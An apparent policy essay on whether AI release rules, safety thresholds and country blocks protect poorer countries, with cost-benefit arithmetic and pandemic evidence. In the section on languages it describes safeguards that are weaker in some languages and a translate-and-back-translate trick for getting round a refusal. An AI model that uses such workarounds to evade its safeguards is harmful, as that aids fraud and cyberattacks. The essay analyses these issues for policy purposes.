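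For Glasswing and verified access, developers consider likely harm to the world or by a particular user. But none of the five rules depends on whether a country's police can trace a thief or its hospitals can restore their computers.

### Safety frameworks assume one world

Developers' safety frameworks set out which dangerous abilities in a model call for stronger safeguards. The 2025 versions of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks all defined these abilities without reference to a country's defences.

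One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological or chemical weapons. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework included a threshold for models that would help with cyberattacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm depends on how well victims can defend themselves, so an assessor could estimate it country by country and add up the results. But the threshold applies to the total, which a disaster in one small country might barely change.

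OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows the problem most clearly because it includes a figure. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Costa Rica's annual output was a little over $60 billion when ransomware gangs attacked the country in 2022, so an attack could wipe out a year of output and still fall short of OpenAI's economic threshold. The threshold for deaths and injuries is fairer to small countries, but it is also an absolute number.

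A good argument for a single standard is that someone who gets a model in one country can use it against people in any other, so the developer has to consider the combined danger. A framework with a single standard could still measure harm by country as well as in worldwide totals, for example by treating the loss of a tenth of any country's annual income as severe.

Anthropic's newer proposal for judging jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) has the same limitation. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. It doesn't consider how exposed the victims are. A jailbreak that helps attackers exploit old, unpatched software would score low if weaker models could already do the same, even though such software may be much more common in countries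 with little cybersecurity capacity.

### Why open-weight models are the same everywhere

None of these controls works on an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The developer has no account to close and can't check where the user lives. The licence can forbid certain uses or exclude certain countries, but a criminal gang is unlikely to obey it. If researchers discover a jailbreak, the developer can improve the next version but can't repair copies people already have. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards.

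Although open-weight models are equally available everywhere, some people are less able to use them. Companies that host these models on their own servers can refuse customers, and running a large model privately takes expensive computers. A scam compound with millions of dollars in revenue can afford those computers more easily than a small university can.

The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the leading closed ones. In Anthropic's tests after the June export order, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 series, was one of the weaker models that could find the same flaws as Fable 5. Those flaws were simple, so the result doesn't show that Kimi could match Mythos on hard ones. But an attacker often needs only a simple flaw. The group behind the largest documented campaign of autumn 2026 ran its agents mostly on DeepSeek.

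In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so as early as December. It warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. If one of those models is open-weight, countries that never received early access to Mythos will face attackers who can use a model as capable as Mythos.

### Do safeguards work equally well in every language?

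A model with the same safeguards everywhere may still protect people unequally if those safeguards work better in some languages than in others. Government AI safety institutes from several countries tested this in a joint exercise led by Singapore, which published the results in 2025. They gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreak attempts.

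The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. How well automated grading matched human judgement also varied, so a developer that relies on it may miss failures in languages its staff don't speak. The two models are now old, so the result doesn't show how large the differences are in the leading models of late 2026. It does show that good results in English aren't enough to establish that safeguards work in other languages.

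A model's weakness in one language can also cause harm outside the countries where people speak it. If the model refuses a request in English, a criminal can translate the request into another language, then translate the answer back.

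## Would release rules that differ by country reduce harm?

A developer whose safeguards protect some countries less than others could use a differentiated release, which treats countries differently. It might withhold a model from countries where police shelter fraud gangs, require stricter identity checks there, or give local defenders extra help.

### The case for the same terms everywhere

Blocking a model across a whole country because its police are weak would also take it away from harmless users, such as a clinic in Malawi that wants help reading X-rays. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) argues that AI is becoming essential for education, work and health care, and that selective restriction "lacks moral justification". The restrictions it describes include companies dividing the market by geography to match demand to supply. Such restrictions are easier to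 condemn than a block meant to prevent crime, but the clinic would lose out under both.

Defenders need the models too. R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* argues that tiered access keeps the best models from defenders who weren't selected to receive them, without stopping attackers from getting models that can find software flaws. This matters most in poor countries, where a bank that can't hire security experts has a lot to gain from a model that finds security flaws in its systems.

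Release rules that differ by country also take a decision away from each country's government, which might reasonably accept more fraud for the sake of better schools and cheaper software. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes how middle powers could offer American or Chinese companies public data, energy or preferential treatment in return for advanced AI, which some would consider a threat to their sovereignty. These countries would have even less bargaining power if access depended on a developer's assessment of their police.

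The American export controls of June 2026 barred every foreign national and showed how little say other countries have over their access to American AI. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that countries that fear losing American AI may choose Chinese models instead. If they switch, American developers would have no control over how they use those models.

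Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023, which provided a rough test of the benefits people lose when a country restricts access. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France, using a sample of more than 8,000. In the first two working days, programmers in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50% less likely to release software, but they soon recovered. Three other measures of their work showed no clear change, and neither did the work of programmers without an affiliation, so the 50% figure probably overstates the damage. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian programmers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. Many more people rely on AI now, so a sudden block would probably do more harm.

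### The case for treating countries differently

The forum post *Will AI resilience protect developing nations?* argues that rich countries' ability to cope with a model doesn't make it safe to release. Coping takes engineers, working hospitals, trusted institutions and contacts at AI companies, and a poor country can't acquire these quickly. In one scenario, a region tries to set up digital banking, but its enemies repeatedly hack the banks with AI until people go back to cash. The region may later buy a finished foreign system and never learn to build its own. The post describes these beliefs as tentative and acknowledges that India and the Democratic Republic of Congo may need separate treatment.

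In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) expect advanced AI to be more harmful in many poorer countries because of similar weaknesses, including fragile state institutions, recurring armed conflict and high trust in technology. *AI-enabled coups will happen first in developing countries* adds that the guardrails protecting people in countries that produce advanced AI don't cover people in countries that only use it.

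These sources argue that poor countries are more vulnerable to harm from AI, but they don't measure how much more harm it does there. Their arguments also don't by themselves justify cutting those countries off. Abungu and colleagues want people who care about the Global South to influence how companies develop AI, while the forum post argues that developers should be more careful about release in general. But their arguments do support the more modest claim that if a model does more harm than good in one country and more good than harm in another, the same release terms can't be best for both.

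### A simple test for blocking a country

As an illustration, blocking a country helps if:

*(1 − a) × (domestic harm + spillover) > benefits lost*

Domestic harm is the harm local offenders do to other residents with the model, and spillover is the harm they do to people abroad. The letter *a* stands for the share of that harm which would continue through other models. Suppose, in invented units, domestic harm is 30, spillover is 50 and the benefits lost are 40.

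| Share of harm that continues (*a*) | Harm prevented | Benefits lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64 | 40 | 24 better |
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 | No change |
| 0.6 | 32 | 40 | 8 worse |

Even when the block passes the test, it leaves residents worse off. At *a* = 0.2, they avoid 24 units of domestic harm but lose 40 units of benefits, while people abroad avoid 40 units of harm without giving up anything. The country's government would have reason to oppose even a perfect block, which would prevent only 30 units of domestic harm for the same loss of benefits. A block might still be defensible if that government shelters scam compounds, but the officials who take the bribes would bear little of the loss.

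Counting in dollars also biases the test against poor countries. A farmer who uses a chatbot to save half his crop may gain only $300, so the benefits of AI in his country look small and a block seems to sacrifice little. The United States ranks fourth in the World Cybercrime Index as a source of cybercrime, but nobody would block it, because the lost benefits would be enormous.

### How much harm would continue?

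The best evidence on how well country blocks work comes from a study of scientists' use of ChatGPT. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) trained software to recognise research summaries that ChatGPT had polished, partly from words it often uses, such as "delve", and ran it on papers that scientists had posted online before formal publication. By August 2023, scientists had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of the papers, and use was 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI didn't offer it, such as China and Russia.

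The ban probably didn't make scientists keener to use AI. More than 80% of the papers from blocked countries came from China, where many scientists want help with English. But when Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, AI use was still higher in the blocked ones. Italy's ban increased the use of Tor, a tool for getting round internet censorship, and searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location.

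OpenAI has tightened its controls since then, and scammers may behave differently from scientists. But a scam gang with millions of dollars should be at least as able as a biologist to get around a block, and it could also write its messages with another company's model. So *a* is probably high for translation and scam scripts, which many models can produce. It may be much lower for difficult hacking, which few models do well and for which developers already check users' identities. A block might therefore reduce harm most if it covered a new hacking model in the months before competitors catch up.

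Honest organisations would find a block harder to avoid than criminals would. A programmer can get around it with a VPN, but a bank can't easily run its fraud checks on an account it isn't allowed to have. A block could therefore remove many of the benefits of AI while leaving much of the crime.

Milder rules may do better than a full block. Suppose stricter identity checks prevent only 20% of the 80 units of harm, or 16 units, and honest users lose 5 units. The net gain is 11 units, whereas a full block at *a* = 0.6 makes things worse by 8. The checks would have to apply to suspicious behaviour as well as location, since a gang in Cambodia can make its accounts appear to be in Thailand.

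Blocking a whole country is also a poor response to a government that misuses AI. Journalists and lawyers who hold the police to account would lose access to the model, while the police could switch to a domestic or open-weight one. A developer could instead refuse to serve the security agencies.

### Attackers abroad

Blocking a model in one country doesn't stop foreigners from attacking that country, because they use the model somewhere else. Suppose AI misuse causes a country 100 units of harm a year, 30 from its own residents and 70 from attackers abroad. At *a* = 0.2, a block prevents 24 of the 30 units from residents and none of the 70 from abroad.

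It could even make those 70 worse. If local banks and response teams also lose the model, and losses to foreign attackers rise by just over a third as a result, the country's total losses return to their earlier level and it has given up the model's other benefits. A small country with few hackers of its own is in the worst position, because nearly all its losses may come from abroad.

### When the harm spreads everywhere

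Some harm can't stay in one country. If AI helped someone make and release a dangerous virus, the spillover could be hundreds of times the domestic harm. If spillover in the test rises from 50 to 10,000, a block helps unless *a* is above 99.6%. In a richer country with benefits of 400, it helps unless *a* is above 96%.

The test would therefore justify blocking that ability in almost any country, so it gives no reason to single out badly governed ones. An attacker needs only one country where the ability is available. For such abilities, the same strict safeguards everywhere make more sense than rules that differ by country.

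COVID-19 offers evidence on how much institutions matter once a disease is spreading. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) studied infection and death rates in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, using estimates that allow for unreported cases. It adjusted infection rates for factors such as income and altitude, and death rates for factors such as age, then compared the adjusted rates with each of 28 measures of health systems, government and society separately.

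| Measure | Linked to fewer infections? | Linked to a lower death rate among infected people? |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in other people | Yes | No |
| More trust in government | Yes | No |
| Less corruption | Yes | No |
| Higher preparedness scores | No | No |
| More effective government | No | No |
| Less fragile state | No | No |

If the links are causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9%. Doing the same for trust in other people might have reduced them by 40.3%. Among richer countries, those with more trust and less corruption also had higher vaccination rates, which is one way trust and low corruption could have reduced infections.

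Bollyky and colleagues caution that their study wasn't designed to identify causes. Trust in other people tends to be low where corruption and inequality are high, and testing one measure at a time can't separate their effects. Trust may also speed the spread of infection, because people who trust one another mix more freely. *Covid-19*, a paper on whether high-trust societies fared better, cites research in which infections peaked early both where trust was low and where it was high.

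A virus released on purpose would also spread from person to person, and governments would again need people to follow advice and accept vaccines, so trust would probably help. But an attacker could choose a deadlier virus and release it in several cities at once, which would leave less time to respond than many countries had in early 2020. Fear might also make people comply whether or not they trusted the government.

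The COVID-19 data show that good institutions wouldn't keep a country safe, since even a 40% reduction would have left most infections in place. People in well-governed countries therefore also need developers to prevent would-be attackers in every country from using AI to help with the deliberate release of a pathogen. The data can't show how likely such a release is or how much AI would help.

### The danger of judging countries by their scores

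A developer that wants different rules for different countries needs a way to sort the countries, and a published index would be the obvious tool. The Global Health Security Index, which rates how well countries can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, shows the risk of relying on one. It came out in October 2019, just before the pandemic.

*The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) compared the index's preparedness scores with COVID-19 deaths per head in major EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths (correlation 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths (−0.55). A developer deciding whether to base release rules on the index could therefore have rejected it in 2020 and adopted it a year later on equally good evidence.

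Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, attribute much of the confusion to missing data. They estimate that rich countries recorded 28.2% of their infections and Sub-Saharan Africa 0.45%. When they used estimates that allow for missing cases, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with 13.5% fewer infections in the first 100 days after a country's first case. Cybercrime figures have the same problem with missing data.

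But Bollyky and colleagues used estimates from the same institute and found no link with preparedness, so missing data can't explain the whole disagreement. The period studied may also matter. Ledesma and colleagues looked only at the first 100 and 300 days, while Bollyky and colleagues covered nearly two years, and preparation may help a country slow an outbreak only at first.

The index may also measure little more than development. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 countries. Countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weaker within the group of advanced economies and within the group of emerging economies.

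A release rule based on a similar index would work almost like a rule against poor countries. World Bank governance scores would have the same drawback, and they are too imprecise to show that a country just above a cut-off is better governed than one just below it. A ministry that feared losing AI access would also have a reason to write impressive plans that nobody carried out. Practical tests, such as whether banks can freeze a stolen payment within an hour, would be harder to fake.

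### Thresholds set for the least protected countries

A developer could instead use the same release terms in every country but design them for the most vulnerable ones. If a model could do severe damage in a country with no incident response team, the developer would strengthen the safeguards until it no longer could.

Work by Bernardi and colleagues gives this some support. They define resilience as a society's capacity to adapt to AI. A resilient society repeatedly identifies risks, chooses responses, carries them out and checks whether they worked. They warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them. The forum post goes further and argues that institutions in most of the developing world won't be ready by 2030.

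The obvious objection is that the rule would burden every other country. Some country will always have almost no defences, so a strict version of the rule would prevent any release. The least protected country may not even be the most endangered. The forum post acknowledges that misuse could be close to zero in places where few people have the skills for it, although attackers abroad could still reach those places.

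A narrower rule that restricts only dangerous capabilities would avoid much of this. Developers could release a model that translates well in every country, while a model that can shut down a power grid would need safeguards strict enough for a country that can't restart its grid. Those safeguards would still block some defenders' legitimate requests, which Bernardi and colleagues recognise as a tradeoff between use and misuse. Verified access can reduce this problem if defenders in poor countries can get it.

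### Early access for their defenders

Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) points out that developers who release a model selectively also decide who gets time to prepare. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects the most capable models to go first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, mostly American firms, and then to other vetted companies. Everyone else would come last and might get only limited products. Leicht fears a division into "frontier haves and have-nots". Developers could change that order by giving early access to banks, hospitals and response teams in the countries that would take longest to recover.

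These organisations are also more likely to lose control of the model through weak security or a corrupt official who sells a password. A security agency could also use it against journalists. Even when the model finds flaws, someone still has to repair them, and the Stimson Center notes that existing arrangements for fixing software often can't keep up with the flaws people already report. If a scan finds 500 flaws and a ministry can fix ten a week, the work takes almost a year, during which the list would be very useful to an attacker.

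A developer could avoid most of these problems by helping to repair a ministry's systems instead of giving it access to a model. The developer could scan the systems itself, or have a trusted regional team do it, and pay for technicians to fix the worst flaws first. Some governments would refuse to let outsiders examine their systems, but for those that agree, an extra technician may help more than access to the best model.

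### Delay before open release

Delay matters most for open-weight models, because developers can't withdraw them after release. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing advanced models in stages so that society has time to adapt.

One developer's delay achieves little if a competitor releases a similar model first. The Stimson Center cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. Catching up also gets cheaper over time. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

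Six months can still be enough for some defences. In that time, a bank can install updates and a phone company can learn to block a new type of scam call, but nobody can train a generation of detectives or clean up a corrupt police force. Delay therefore suits problems with a known fix, and it works only if the people who need the fix hear about it. Developers would have to tell banks and governments in poorer countries what the next model can do before it arrives.

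The Stimson Center worries that governments and companies put effort into restricting access when they should put it into repairs. That criticism is fair if nobody makes repairs during a delay in release. Leicht thinks defences can reduce the need for restrictions, since developers hold models back partly because the world is so easy to attack.

### Paying for local defences

Bernardi and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies to fund adaptation directly. The forum post suggests that developers could commit to working with local partners to strengthen defences in the places where they offer their models. Local defences also work against foreign attackers and against criminals who use other companies' models, which a block does not.

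Policing and fraud controls could also be better value than a block. In the earlier example, a block at *a* = 0.2 produced a net gain of 24. Suppose policing and fraud controls cost 10 and prevent 45% of the same 80 units of harm, or 36 units. The net gain is then 26, and residents keep access to the model.

The 45% figure is invented, though, and researchers have little evidence that capacity-building programmes reduce damage. A corrupt official who sells protection to a scam gang may also steal the money meant to stop it. Donors can limit the theft by paying for results that outsiders can check, such as the hours a payment system stays up or the share of stolen money that banks freeze. They can also fund independent fraud hotlines or regional response teams instead of a ministry. Where rulers profit from the fraud, money for defences will do little to stop the gangs, but it can still help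 protect victims elsewhere.

Buying defences from abroad might work, according to the forum post, but it would mean a loss of sovereignty. The post also questions whether poor countries can copy rich ones the way most airports copied security procedures after the attacks of September 2001, because most defences against AI need complex infrastructure. Training local technicians is slower than buying a finished system, but the country can keep using their skills if the supplier leaves.

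### Compensating victims across borders

Some attacks will succeed anyway, and most victims have no practical way to claim compensation from a foreign company. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* explains that national law falls short because a victim has to establish which country's court can hear the case and whose law applies, and because courts and insurance markets are much weaker in some countries than in others. The paper gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company may be liable, but the law on the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Compensation for deliberate misuse is even harder to get, because the victim may never identify the criminal who is mainly responsible.

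The paper considers solutions used in fields such as nuclear power and vaccines. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it wasn't careless. Liability channelling directs all claims to one party, so victims don't have to work out which company in a long chain was at fault. A pooled fund spreads the cost of large losses among many contributors. The paper doesn't propose a specific scheme, partly on the grounds that rival governments probably wouldn't agree on one. It also questions whether taxpayers should cover private companies' AI risks, as they sometimes do for vaccines, which benefit the public more clearly.

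An AI fund could pay victims whenever a cyberattack shut down a hospital or payment system for more than, say, three days. They wouldn't have to prove which model the attacker used, or even that the attacker used AI. But careful developers would then pay for harm done with their competitors' models, while the maker of a free open-weight model might pay nothing. The fund could partly fix this by charging less to developers with better safeguards, but it would still need governments to make open-weight developers contribute, including those in China.

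How a scheme calculates payments could also bring back country blocks. If a developer paid according to where offenders lived, it would have a reason to leave countries with many scammers, and honest users there would lose the model. If it paid according to where victims lived, leaving the victims' countries would save it little, because attackers elsewhere could still reach them. Helping the victims' banks and hospitals defend themselves might then be the cheapest way to reduce its payments.
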